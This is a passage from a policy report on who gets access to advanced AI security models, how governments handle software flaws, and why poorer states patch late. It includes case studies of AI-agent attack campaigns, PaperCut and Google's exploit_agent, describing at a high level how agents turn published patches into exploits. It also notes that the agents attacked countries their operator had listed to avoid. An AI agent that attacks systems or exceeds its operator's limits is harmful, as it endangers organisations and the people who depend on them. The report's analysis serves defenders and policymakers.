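| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview in April, for testing | Less than a month |
| US National Security Agency | Mythos by 4 June, according to unnamed sources | Two months or less |
| CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency | Full access to Mythos Preview from about 10 June | About two months |
| ENISA (European Union) | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September | About five months |
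| CERT-In (India) | Mythos, by early November | About seven months |
| NATO | Membership of Glasswing, reported in September | Unknown |

Anthropic forecast in June that rivals would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The seven-month delay may therefore have left a government that joined in November with little time to repair its systems before attackers could use a similar model.

Anthropic has opened other routes to the model. Since 21 August, business customers of its Claude Security product have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan code they own (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic, 2026). They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it harder for an attacker to misuse. Anthropic is also working with security firms that want to build Mythos 5 into their products. A government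 agency could benefit by buying one of these products.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, for organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. Each organisation's tier in this verification programme determines what security work it may do with the model. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, India, announced that it had access. The Tech Portal noted that the company did not say which tier it was on or what it had used the model for.

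By December 2026, the Commerce Department's licence requirement for Mythos and Fable had been gone for five months. A new export rule that took effect on 19 November covers advanced chips and the data centres that use them. The rule also removes the unenforced licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It adds licence requirements, with exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries may find it harder to build large data centres of their own, but the rule does not stop their governments from using a model that runs in the United States.

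A foreign government's access to Mythos now depends mainly on Anthropic. US officials still have a say, since Anthropic wrote in August that it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published rules for choosing which countries get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the broader point that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

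### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order lets the US government get new models before anyone else outside the company, if the developer agrees (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The process starts with classified tests of what a model can do in cyberspace. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the federal government the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together. The developer decides when everyone else gets access.

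An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days of early access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Trump declined to sign that draft because of concerns about stifling the industry, and the version he signed less than two weeks later made only one substantive change, to the length of early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also reported that companies had worried about overregulation.

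The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. TechTarget questions how voluntary cooperation will be for companies that sell to federal agencies or want to. Developers gained another reason to cooperate in June, when the Commerce Department used export law, a separate power, to force a model off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process.

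Thirty days is enough to search a great deal of code but usually too short to get the flaws fixed. Even the large Glasswing firms took more than 90 days to fix most flaws reported by outsiders. During those 30 days, a federal agency could repair software it had written, disconnect vulnerable machines or watch them more closely. For most commercial products, it would still have to wait for the vendor's patch, which would reach other countries at about the same time.

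The order's other main measure is a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury and formed with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. It is meant to coordinate who searches which software, check that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. Anthropic has agreed to take part.

This could help other countries if it gets more flaws fixed at their source. It could also give American agencies and companies earlier warning, because members would hear about some flaws before a patch existed. The order does not provide for sharing that information with other governments. It also leaves open whether the NSA, which helps set up the clearinghouse, may use what it learns there for spying.

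### Who learns of a flaw before the patch exists

In November 2017, the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws. When an agency discovers a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security consider whether to tell the vendor. They look at how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and how useful it would be for intelligence. If they keep the flaw secret, they review that decision each year.

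The officials can also choose something in between, such as secretly warning American and allied government agencies without telling the vendor. Allies could then disconnect or protect the affected systems, while a country outside those alliances would not know there was a problem.

Under the rules, flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign partners need not go through the full process. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the government keeps a flaw secret. The first unclassified report, which covered 2023, gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed (39) but not the number it had kept secret.

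Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a similar process in 2018. Officials start by assuming that disclosure is in the national interest, and need a reason to keep a flaw secret. The National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, has a strong influence on the decision, but it is part of GCHQ. The process has two exceptions that matter for other countries: flaws that a foreign partner has already considered and shared with Britain, and flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports. GCHQ says nobody would write a patch for unsupported software. But agencies that cannot afford to replace old software would still benefit from a warning, because they could disconnect the systems that run it.

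These committees were designed for flaws that skilled people found slowly. An intelligence agency that found them at a rate similar to Mozilla's with Mythos Preview would have far more decisions to make, and neither government has explained how its process would handle the increase.

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A vendor can rarely write and test a patch that fast, so officials will often know about a flaw while every user is still exposed. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. An engineer at the company had reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers.

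It is less certain what Chinese officials do with the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports can pass from the ministry to organisations connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why hackers based in China were using more zero-days. That is plausible, but the increase could have other causes. Neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso followed a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report to an attack.

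If AI helps Chinese vendors find more flaws in their own products, they will have to report more flaws to the ministry under the rule. This could happen without any Chinese access to Mythos. Mosk found that Chinese vendors published more flaws after April, and they would have had to report flaws of this kind to the ministry first.

Most small states have no comparable source. They have few software vendors to report to them, so their CSIRTs generally learn about a flaw from the public advisory, at the same time as attackers. An ally or a vendor can choose to warn them earlier.

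### What is known about offensive use

The evidence that the NSA attacks anyone with Mythos is much weaker than the evidence for its past use of secret flaws, of which EternalBlue is the best-known example. According to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported on 4 June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy the model for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency. One source told the Financial Times that Mythos "would be useful" for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

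This report relies on unnamed people, and the source it quotes describes what the model could do, not an operation that took place. It appeared during a legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. The two sides could still have worked together on cyber operations, but the dispute makes their relationship hard for outsiders to judge.

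The two countries the source mentioned are also large and have capable hackers. The report is some evidence that the NSA wanted Mythos for attack, but not that the agency used it against small or poor countries.

Other governments probably have similar plans, since any intelligence agency that searches for flaws would want a tool that speeds up the work. For most of them, this is an inference from their interests. The published tests and the companies' disclosures do not show how many flaws a state has found with AI and kept secret.

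### Agencies left out in countries that have access

A country can have early access while most of its public bodies do not. CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only in about the second week of June, two months after the launch. A week later it still had no clear guidance from the White House about the model, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the Financial Times is right, the NSA was already working with Anthropic's engineers while CISA was waiting for full access.

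The executive order was partly an attempt to close this gap. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and small utilities get AI security tools. These could include the covered models where appropriate, though a rural hospital would still need someone who knew how to act on the results.

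In the EU, ENISA's access does not give the model to a national agency in Portugal or Bulgaria, because ENISA supports member states but does not run their ministries' computers. The Next Web expected that member states would want Mythos's findings for their own agencies and that banks would want direct access. It gave Glasswing's price as $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Searching large amounts of code at those prices could become expensive for an agency. According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are planning a common system for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they hope to have ready by the end of 2026.

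CERT-In has the model, but a senior Indian official told The Indian Express that the agency was running only small, controlled experiments because it did not want to send sensitive government data to somebody else's servers. India's financial markets regulator had raised similar concerns in May. American agencies can at least rely on US law and courts if something goes wrong, but a foreign government has to decide whether to show the weak points of its most important systems to a company in another country. CERT-In has so far kept those systems out of its tests.

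## Why do fixes reach poorly resourced agencies late or not at all?

A government can benefit from Mythos without having access to it, because a patch that Microsoft or Google produces with the model is available in Bhutan on the same day as in the United States. For a ministry that runs mostly software from such vendors, it may matter little which governments got the model first. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are pessimistic about organisations with weak security but accept that these organisations benefit when well-equipped vendors patch the products they use.

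This argument holds almost entirely for some services. When a vendor runs the software on its own servers, as with hosted email, it also installs the patch, so a slow customer doesn't delay the fix. Murphy and Stone point out that hosted products get fixed faster than products that customers run themselves.

Elsewhere the benefit is smaller, because the customer has to install the patch and some software never gets one.

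### Where the benefit gets lost

Even in rich countries, organisations can be slow to install fixes. Murphy and Stone cite UK government research from 2025 which found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This is an imperfect measure of how fast firms patch, because much software updates itself and some firms may ignore their own policies. It is also weak evidence about public agencies, because the research covered businesses.

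An organisation can respond quickly to a warning and still leave a system unpatched. On 6 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted the credit agency Equifax, whose staff circulated the warning and finished patching within days, but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed and shut it down 76 days later.

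Equifax, a large firm with a security department and regular audits, had no complete inventory of its software and relied on employees to remember what each application used. Its auditors had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools years earlier, but the company had not acted on the advice. A ministry that has never listed its machines has a harder job, because it cannot tell whether a given warning applies to it.

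Some software is built into other products, which adds another delay. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that many websites and devices use to encrypt their connections. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But many industrial controllers and network devices also contained OpenSSL, and their owners had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test its own update. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that the update never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

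Unsupported software has the same problem permanently, as with the Windows XP machines in England's hospitals. Unlicensed copies can be just as exposed if the vendor withholds updates from them or the office has switched updates off to avoid detection. It is hard to know how many government computers run unlicensed copies, since agencies have good reason not to report them.

All of this work needs people. The World Bank study *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 4 million cybersecurity jobs were unfilled worldwide in 2023, and reports that the shortage particularly affects civilian government, small firms and developing countries. The estimate comes from ISC2, which certifies security professionals and so has some interest in a large number. PressAfrik's *Afrique subsaharienne* quotes a World Bank estimate that sub-Saharan Africa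 alone is short of 100,000 specialists.

Bhutan's small national CSIRT handled about 1,200 incidents between 2016 and 2023 and issued more than 600 alerts about flaws and scams, or about six a month, according to the World Bank (2025). By Mosk's figures, attackers use about 50 of each month's new flaws within three months. Many of those 50 will be in products that nobody in Bhutan runs, and one alert can cover several flaws, so six alerts a month may be a sensible selection. But someone still has to choose which flaws to include, and the number of flaws is growing.

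Teams with small budgets can still work quickly. A CSIRT that the World Bank helped set up for Bangladesh's online government services has resolved 70 per cent of reported incidents within two hours. But that figure measures how quickly the team handles reported incidents, not whether ministries had installed patches beforehand.

Fixes from vendors help least with software that a country has built for itself. A customs system written by a local contractor, or a payment program that only three banks use, gets no patch from Microsoft. Such a program may never have had a CVE, and no company with a strong model has a commercial reason to examine it. The agency then has to find and fix the flaws itself, and it may have neither the source code nor anyone able to change it.

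Until now, obscurity has given such programs some protection. An attacker who studies Windows can use what they learn against millions of machines, while one who studies a single country's land registry software gets only one victim. If a model could do this work with little effort, the protection would weaken, first for systems that face the internet, since an attacker can probe those without having the code.

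### What the country figures measure

Countries differ most clearly in how much they spend. Governments in the United States and Canada spend more than $30 per person on cybersecurity, while those of India and Mexico spend less than $1, according to Vergara Cobos. The figures date from 2024 or earlier. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* later rounded them to $30 and $1 and omitted the word "government", so readers could mistake them for each country's total spending.

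A ratio of more than 30 to 1 probably overstates the difference in what the money buys, because Indian security engineers earn much less than American ones. Foreign software and consultants, however, may cost about the same everywhere. India has over a billion people, so it can pay for a large national team with even a fraction of a dollar per person. A country of one million that spent $1 per person would have only $1 million a year for all its ministries, hospitals and tax offices. India and Mexico are therefore poor guides to the small states most at risk.

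Cybersecurity capacity is roughly how well a country can prevent, detect and recover from attacks. It is weak in 77 per cent of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks, compared with 12 per cent of high-income countries. These widely quoted World Bank figures appeared in *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article published on 30 November in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

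The newspaper credits *Finance and Prosperity 2025*, part of the Bank's series on financial sectors. That may be the wrong edition, since PressAfrik's report from the same month cites *Finance and Prosperity 2026*. The Ghanaian article's banking figures stop at 2024, which fits the 2025 edition, and the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Finance And Prosperity 2025* (2025) is dated September 2025. But the article also relays a warning about frontier models that find and exploit flaws with growing autonomy, which sounds more like 2026. If the 2025 edition is the source, the percentages could be up to a year older than the coverage suggests.

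These figures are also easy to misread. The 77 per cent covers only the emerging economies whose financial sectors are most at risk, and this group is probably small. The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2024* assessed financial risk in 50 countries, only some of which would fall into the highest-risk group. If the group had 13 members, 77 per cent would mean ten countries. The 12 per cent covers high-income countries in general. Since countries with riskier financial sectors tend to have weaker cyber defences, a comparison of all emerging economies with all high-income ones would probably show a narrower gap.

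By other measures, poorer countries are catching up, at least in their formal plans and commitments. The number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 76 in 2018 to 136 in 2024, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in New Telegraph's *World Bank*. Vergara Cobos finds that low-income countries improved most on the ITU's index of cybersecurity commitments between 2020 and 2024. On her measures, certain middle-income countries look most at risk. They have put many services online but have below-median protection.

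A national cybersecurity strategy or index score is weak evidence of whether anyone updated the servers. In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) examine the best-known assessment of national cybersecurity capacity, which its developers and partners have carried out more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors score a country mainly from workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups. Albayaydh and Flechais argue that the result describes how developed the institutions are, not how far their protection reaches. Their evidence concerns households with smart cameras and voice assistants, but the caution also applies to government offices, because a country can score well for having a CSIRT whose advice its ministries ignore.

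There seems to be no published comparison of how long governments in different countries, or at different income levels, take to install patches. This may be partly because about 90 per cent of cybersecurity research centres on the United States, as Vergara Cobos notes. Poorer governments' budgets and staffing make it reasonable to infer that they patch more slowly, but the size of the difference is unknown.

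### Trailing-edge organisations and states

Murphy and Stone explain why slow patching may become more harmful. They call companies "leading-edge" if they take cyber risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. "Trailing-edge organizations" have old software and too few security staff, and are slow to install patches.

Many trailing-edge companies have so far escaped serious attack, and Murphy and Stone think this is because attackers lacked skilled people, not easy targets. A small manufacturer could usually get away with spending little on security if attacking it wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. AI reduces the effort each attack takes, because a model can do much of the work or coach a beginner through it. It also makes attackers harder to identify by removing some of the personal habits that investigators look for. And it shortens the time between a patch and a working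 exploit. One of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours, working from the public description and the code's change history.

AI also helps defenders, but Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge companies to get less of that help. Code review tools are becoming cheaper for everyone because programming languages are the same everywhere. A tool that lists a company's machines or monitors its network might well have found Equifax's forgotten application, but each company has to adapt such a tool to its own systems. Companies that wait until after an attack would be hiring at the same time as everyone else.

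The evidence since Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025 is mixed. Newer models are much better at writing exploits, as the two predicted, but Mosk has so far found no clear rise in attacks on the Glasswing firms' flaws. Murphy and Stone were probably too confident that writing fixes is not a bottleneck. They cite Google's claim that, for 96.9 per cent of the flaws its researchers reported, vendors fixed the flaw before the deadline for publishing it, normally 90 days. The Glasswing firms took longer than 90 days over most of the outside reports that Mosk tracked. So some of the delay that poorer agencies face comes from the vendor, and rich agencies face it too.

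In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) extend the argument from companies to countries. They place a country on the trailing edge if its adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders lack them because of price, missing infrastructure or another state's export decision. They give no data for this extension, and it changes the meaning of "trailing edge". Murphy and Stone's companies trail because they invest too little and change too slowly, and access to a model would not fix either problem. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves report that AI-run attacks up to mid-2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

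Security may well differ more between agencies in one country than it does, on average, between two countries. The same country may have a central bank with excellent security and a provincial health office with none. The British hospitals that WannaCry hit would count as trailing-edge, although Britain has one of the world's most capable signals intelligence agencies.

The argument about money only partly applies to governments, because a foreign ministry can't hope, as a company can, that nobody will bother to attack it. In Vergara Cobos's figures, 59 per cent of publicly disclosed incidents in developing countries had political motives such as protest or espionage, compared with 20 per cent in rich countries. Private firms in developing countries often have no duty to disclose attacks, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, a spy who wants a particular ministry's files may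 already have been willing to pay for the attack. Cheaper attacks would make more difference to a land registry or a town council, which until now was rarely worth attacking.

A contributor to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, sees reason for optimism about the most serious conflicts. He argues that AI automation makes the least difference when state-sponsored attackers target large, well-funded organisations, because their big networks and plentiful data make their defensive AI work better. This is plausible for a major bank or the Pentagon, but a small state's ministry may face the same attackers without the funding or data that the argument depends on.

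The part about capacity applies better to governments, and may even be stronger for small states. A company that lacks security staff can hire them from a competitor, but a ministry in a small country that does the same may be taking them from another ministry. Vergara Cobos notes that rich governments influence the whole market through their large purchases and their standards. A small state that buys a few thousand licences presumably has little say in how long the vendor supports an old version. However, governments have powers that companies lack, such as ordering every agency to install a patch.

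### An invented example with two states

A simple calculation shows how slow installation and fast exploits combine. The two states and all their numbers are invented.

State A and state B receive the same patch on day 0. The share of systems still unpatched after t days is

unpatched share = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the number of days it takes to patch half of the remaining systems. In A, h is 5 days, so half the systems are unpatched after 5 days, a quarter after 10 and an eighth after 15. In B, h is 40 days.

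A working exploit appears on day e, which opens the exposure window for every system still unpatched. Systems that already have the patch count as zero. Adding up the unpatched share for every day from e onwards gives the average exposure window across all systems:

mean exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−e/h)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. The first factor is the average time to install the patch, about 7 days in A and 58 in B. The second is the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit appears.

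| | Exploit on day 20 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: systems unpatched when the exploit appears | 6% | 87% |
| B: systems unpatched when the exploit appears | 71% | 98% |
| A: mean exposure | 0.45 days | 6.3 days |
| B: mean exposure | 41 days | 57 days |
| B's exposure as a multiple of A's | About 90 | About 9 |

If the exploit appears on day 1 instead of day 20, exposure rises by about 16 days in B and 6 in A. Yet the ratio of B's exposure to A's falls from about 90 to 9, because A can patch nearly everything in 20 days but not in one.

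The relevant comparison depends on how attackers behave. If they work steadily through every open system they can find, B loses more because its systems stay open for more days. If they can attack only a few targets and choose the easiest, the share of systems still open in each state matters too. When the exploit appears on day 20, they will find far more open systems in B. When it appears on day 1, they will find plenty in both states and may prefer the richer one for at least the first week, though B will remain open long after that.

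It would help B more to patch faster than to face slower attackers. If the exploit appears on day 1, halving h to 20 days would cut B's exposure from 57 days to 28. Delaying the exploit until day 20 would cut it only to 41 days.

The formula assumes that every system eventually gets the patch, but Equifax's did not. If officials in A have lost track of one machine in 20 and never patch those machines, and the exploit appears on day 20, A's mean exposure over the first year after the patch rises from 0.45 days to nearly 18. A state that already patches quickly would therefore reduce its exposure more by finding its forgotten machines than by any further gain in speed.

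Early knowledge of a flaw matters most when attackers have the exploit before there is a patch. If they have it 30 days before, both states are exposed for those 30 days, and total exposure is about 37 days in A and 88 in B. An early warning could shorten both periods if B also received it and had the staff to act on it.

Real patching is less regular than these curves. Offices often install updates in monthly batches, and they treat some flaws as more urgent than others. Some systems also matter more than others, so a single unpatched server that holds the tax records may be worse than a thousand unpatched laptops.

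## Are smaller countries exploited first?

The claim that smaller countries are exploited first could mean that attackers reach them earlier, hit them more often for their size, or do more harm with each attack. The evidence is strongest for greater harm, although the clearest case predates current AI models. Whether attackers hit smaller countries more often depends on whether "smaller" means small or poor. The idea that attackers reach them earlier is still conjecture.

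Poverty, more than small size, causes the shortage of money and staff that slows patching. Singapore is rich with about 6 million people, while Nigeria is poor with more than 200 million. However, a very small state may be short of specialists even if it is fairly well off.

### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed public record of an AI-run attack across many countries concerns PaperCut, a program that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker published an advisory about two serious flaws. Attackers had already begun to exploit them, and the company issued emergency patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

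Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began preparing a much larger campaign. The fullest account is *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* by GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a network of decoy sensors. The attacker relied on AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

- 31 August, 14:44 UTC: the attacker started with an empty workspace, the public advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch.
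- 18:39: the agents broke into their first real victim, in Australia, just under four hours after the start.
- 21:00: they had full administrative control of that victim's network.
- 1 September, 08:30: the mass attack began. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.
- 2 September, 15:45: GreyNoise recorded the last new break-in.

By then, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise found that the attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations. The number is low partly because the attacker left many victims alone after the first break-in, so it doesn't show that the other networks were well defended.

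The four hours measure how fast the attacker turned a published fix into a working attack, not how fast AI finds unknown flaws. They also don't show how much time AI saved, because GreyNoise doesn't estimate how long a skilled team would have needed without it. WannaCry spread around the world in a day without AI. Blackpoint Cyber, a second security company that investigated the campaign, concluded in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* that the main effect of AI was to reduce the human work of writing, correcting and repeating the attack across hundreds of systems.

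The attacker's agents used a publicly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Keeping Mythos from the public therefore could not have prevented this campaign. A government with access to Mythos would still have had to install PaperCut's patch within about four days to be safe, and many well-run organisations take longer.

### Where the victims were

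GreyNoise counted compromised installations by country. The table gives a selection, with rates calculated from approximate populations.

| Country | Compromised installations | Per million people | Networks fully controlled | On the attacker's list of countries to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 0.3 | 1 | No |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 0.9 | 3 | No |
| France | 31 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
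| Portugal | 16 | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| Switzerland | 14 | 1.6 | 0 | No |
| Singapore | 11 | 1.8 | 0 | No |
| South Africa | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| Brazil | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| India | 3 | 0.002 | 0 | No |
| Botswana | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

About nine in ten of the 440 installations were in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income. Among those countries, the smaller ones often had more compromised installations per person, and Singapore, Switzerland and Portugal each had at least five times the rate of the United States. These figures give some support to the claim that attackers hit small countries more often for their size, but they don't support the claim that attackers hit poor countries more often.

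Population is a crude measure for comparing countries because a country can only have PaperCut victims if it has PaperCut customers. GreyNoise attributes the many American victims in education to the program's customer base. A fair comparison of risk would divide each country's victims by the number of PaperCut servers there that attackers could reach over the internet, a figure GreyNoise does not publish. Portugal may have patched slowly, or it may have many schools that use the program.

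The attacker also tried to leave many poorer countries alone. A list from earlier campaigns named 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, most former Soviet states, Bangladesh, Tanzania, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Russian-speaking criminals commonly avoid Russia and its neighbours to stay out of trouble with the police at home. GreyNoise does not explain the other choices, but the attacker may have expected victims in those countries to pay less.

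The agents did not always follow the list. They compromised twenty installations in eight of the countries that the attacker meant to avoid, about half of all the installations compromised outside high-income countries. This is worrying for poorer states, because a criminal's lack of interest protects them less if the criminal's software attacks them anyway.

GreyNoise's account offers little evidence that poorer countries are exploited first. The first real victim was in Australia, and GreyNoise does not give the order of the rest by country. When agents can attack hundreds of organisations in two days, the order may not matter much. A state that patches slowly may suffer most in the weeks afterwards, when other attackers pick up the same exploit and most systems elsewhere have been patched. GreyNoise's counts cover only the first days, so they would miss this. In the exposure calculation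 for two invented states, most of the slower state's additional exposure also comes late.

The campaign also provides little evidence about governments. Schools and other educational bodies had 204 of the installations, while government and the public sector had nine. The attacker did not gain full control of any of those nine networks.

### Google's report on exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on how attackers use AI, described a more automated system called exploit_agent. Google's analysts had found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system connects several AI models and compares popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw that the patch removed. It then writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate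 the whole process "without a human in the loop".

The system mainly threatens organisations that patch slowly, because it works from existing fixes. But its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). France is a large, rich country. Notes in the system's files were in Russian, and one described the system as a pilot.

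It is unclear how well exploit_agent works. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not establish that the operator used the system's own exploits to steal it. The operator may have stolen some of the data by ordinary means, since the same server held scripts for guessing passwords. Google also did not identify the victims or say how many there were.

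Google's analysts add that current attack systems of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. These traces help only organisations that are looking for them. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of PHP, a language used to build websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Security researchers still had to check each one, and a national CSIRT with a handful of staff could not have checked them all.

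Other groups are trying similar tools. Help Net Security reports that the FBI warned on 13 November about a freely available tool that attackers had used since August against government, health and energy organisations, among others. Google also found suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such tools. These warnings show that governments are among the targets but do not compare small states with large ones.

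### The IMF's figure on time to patch

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that software providers had almost no time to patch before exploitation in more than 70 per cent of reported cases so far that year (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). This was more than double the share in 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days.

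The IMF does not name the source of its data, but the numbers closely resemble those of the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026), the project found that attackers were already exploiting 73.2 per cent of flaws before their official disclosure, compared with 31 per cent five years earlier. The average delay before exploitation fell from nearly a year to just over a day. If the IMF used this source, its figure needs several qualifications.

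The percentage applies only to the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By Mosk's counts, 70 per cent of those would be about 35 flaws a month.

The Zero Day Clock also starts counting when a flaw becomes public, according to IT Brief New Zealand. By then, the vendor may have known about the flaw for months and have a patch ready. It would be more accurate to say that users had no time to install a patch after the announcement.

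The percentage of flaws exploited before disclosure is also a better measure than the average time from disclosure to exploitation, because a few very early exploits can make the average negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 100 days before it, the average is minus one day, although only one flaw in ten was a zero-day. The project's average on 23 July 2026 was minus 8 hours. IT Brief New Zealand took this to mean that attackers had exploited most of the flaws before disclosure, but the average alone doesn't establish that.

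Recent years may look worse than they are if the project groups flaws by the year of disclosure. A flaw disclosed in September 2026 that attackers first use in September 2027 is missing from the 2026 figures, while the 2021 figures can include flaws first used up to five years after disclosure. The true change since 2021 would then be smaller than the change on the chart.

VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, reports a much lower figure than the IMF: 28.96 per cent of the flaws it listed as exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Part of the difference may be a real increase in 2026. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. But a jump from 29 to more than 70 per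 cent in one year probably also reflects different ways of counting. Attackers are very likely getting faster, but it is hard to say by how much.

The 70 per cent figure is not broken down by country, so it is not evidence that attackers reach emerging markets earlier. It may even suggest that rich and poor states are equally exposed in one respect, since the ability to patch quickly does not help until a patch exists. Rich states still have other advantages, such as staff who notice an intruder and money to rebuild.

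IMF officials do think poorer countries are in particular danger, but for other reasons. Caio Ferreira, who works on financial stability at the Fund, said many emerging markets had not put enough resources into preventing attacks, according to Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats*. An IMF report in May had made a similar point about weak defences and limited resources, according to Pakistan Today's *IMF warns AI powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026). These are reasonable judgements about how well countries could cope with an attack, but neither came with a count of victims.

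### Whether attacks on poorer countries are growing faster

According to the World Bank, the number of incidents between 2014 and 2023 grew by a factor of 3.1 in countries with weak cybersecurity and doubled in the others. These increases are equivalent to about 13 per cent and 8 per cent a year.

This is some evidence that attackers are paying more attention to weakly defended countries, but despite the faster growth, those countries may still have fewer incidents than the others. If the weakly defended countries had begun with 100 incidents and the others with 1,000, they would have ended with 310 and 2,000 respectively. The weakly defended countries' share of all incidents would have risen from 9 to 13 per cent, but the others would still have had more than six times as many.

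Public records probably understate poorer countries' share of attacks because their disclosure laws are weak, but the same records can overstate growth if recording improves. A country that went from recording one attack in ten to recording one in five would see its count double with no change in the number of attacks. If that happened across the weak countries, their attacks really grew to about 1.55 times the earlier level, a smaller increase than in the other countries. Many of the weak countries also moved services online during the decade, which gave attackers more targets. Restricted AI models cannot explain any of the difference, because the period ended more than two years before Mythos Preview.

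GreyNoise's count avoids part of the reporting problem because it comes from observing the attacker, not from victims' reports. It still included few victims in poorer countries. The count covers only one campaign by one criminal, who had a list of places to avoid, but it makes it harder to argue that unreported victims would reverse the pattern.

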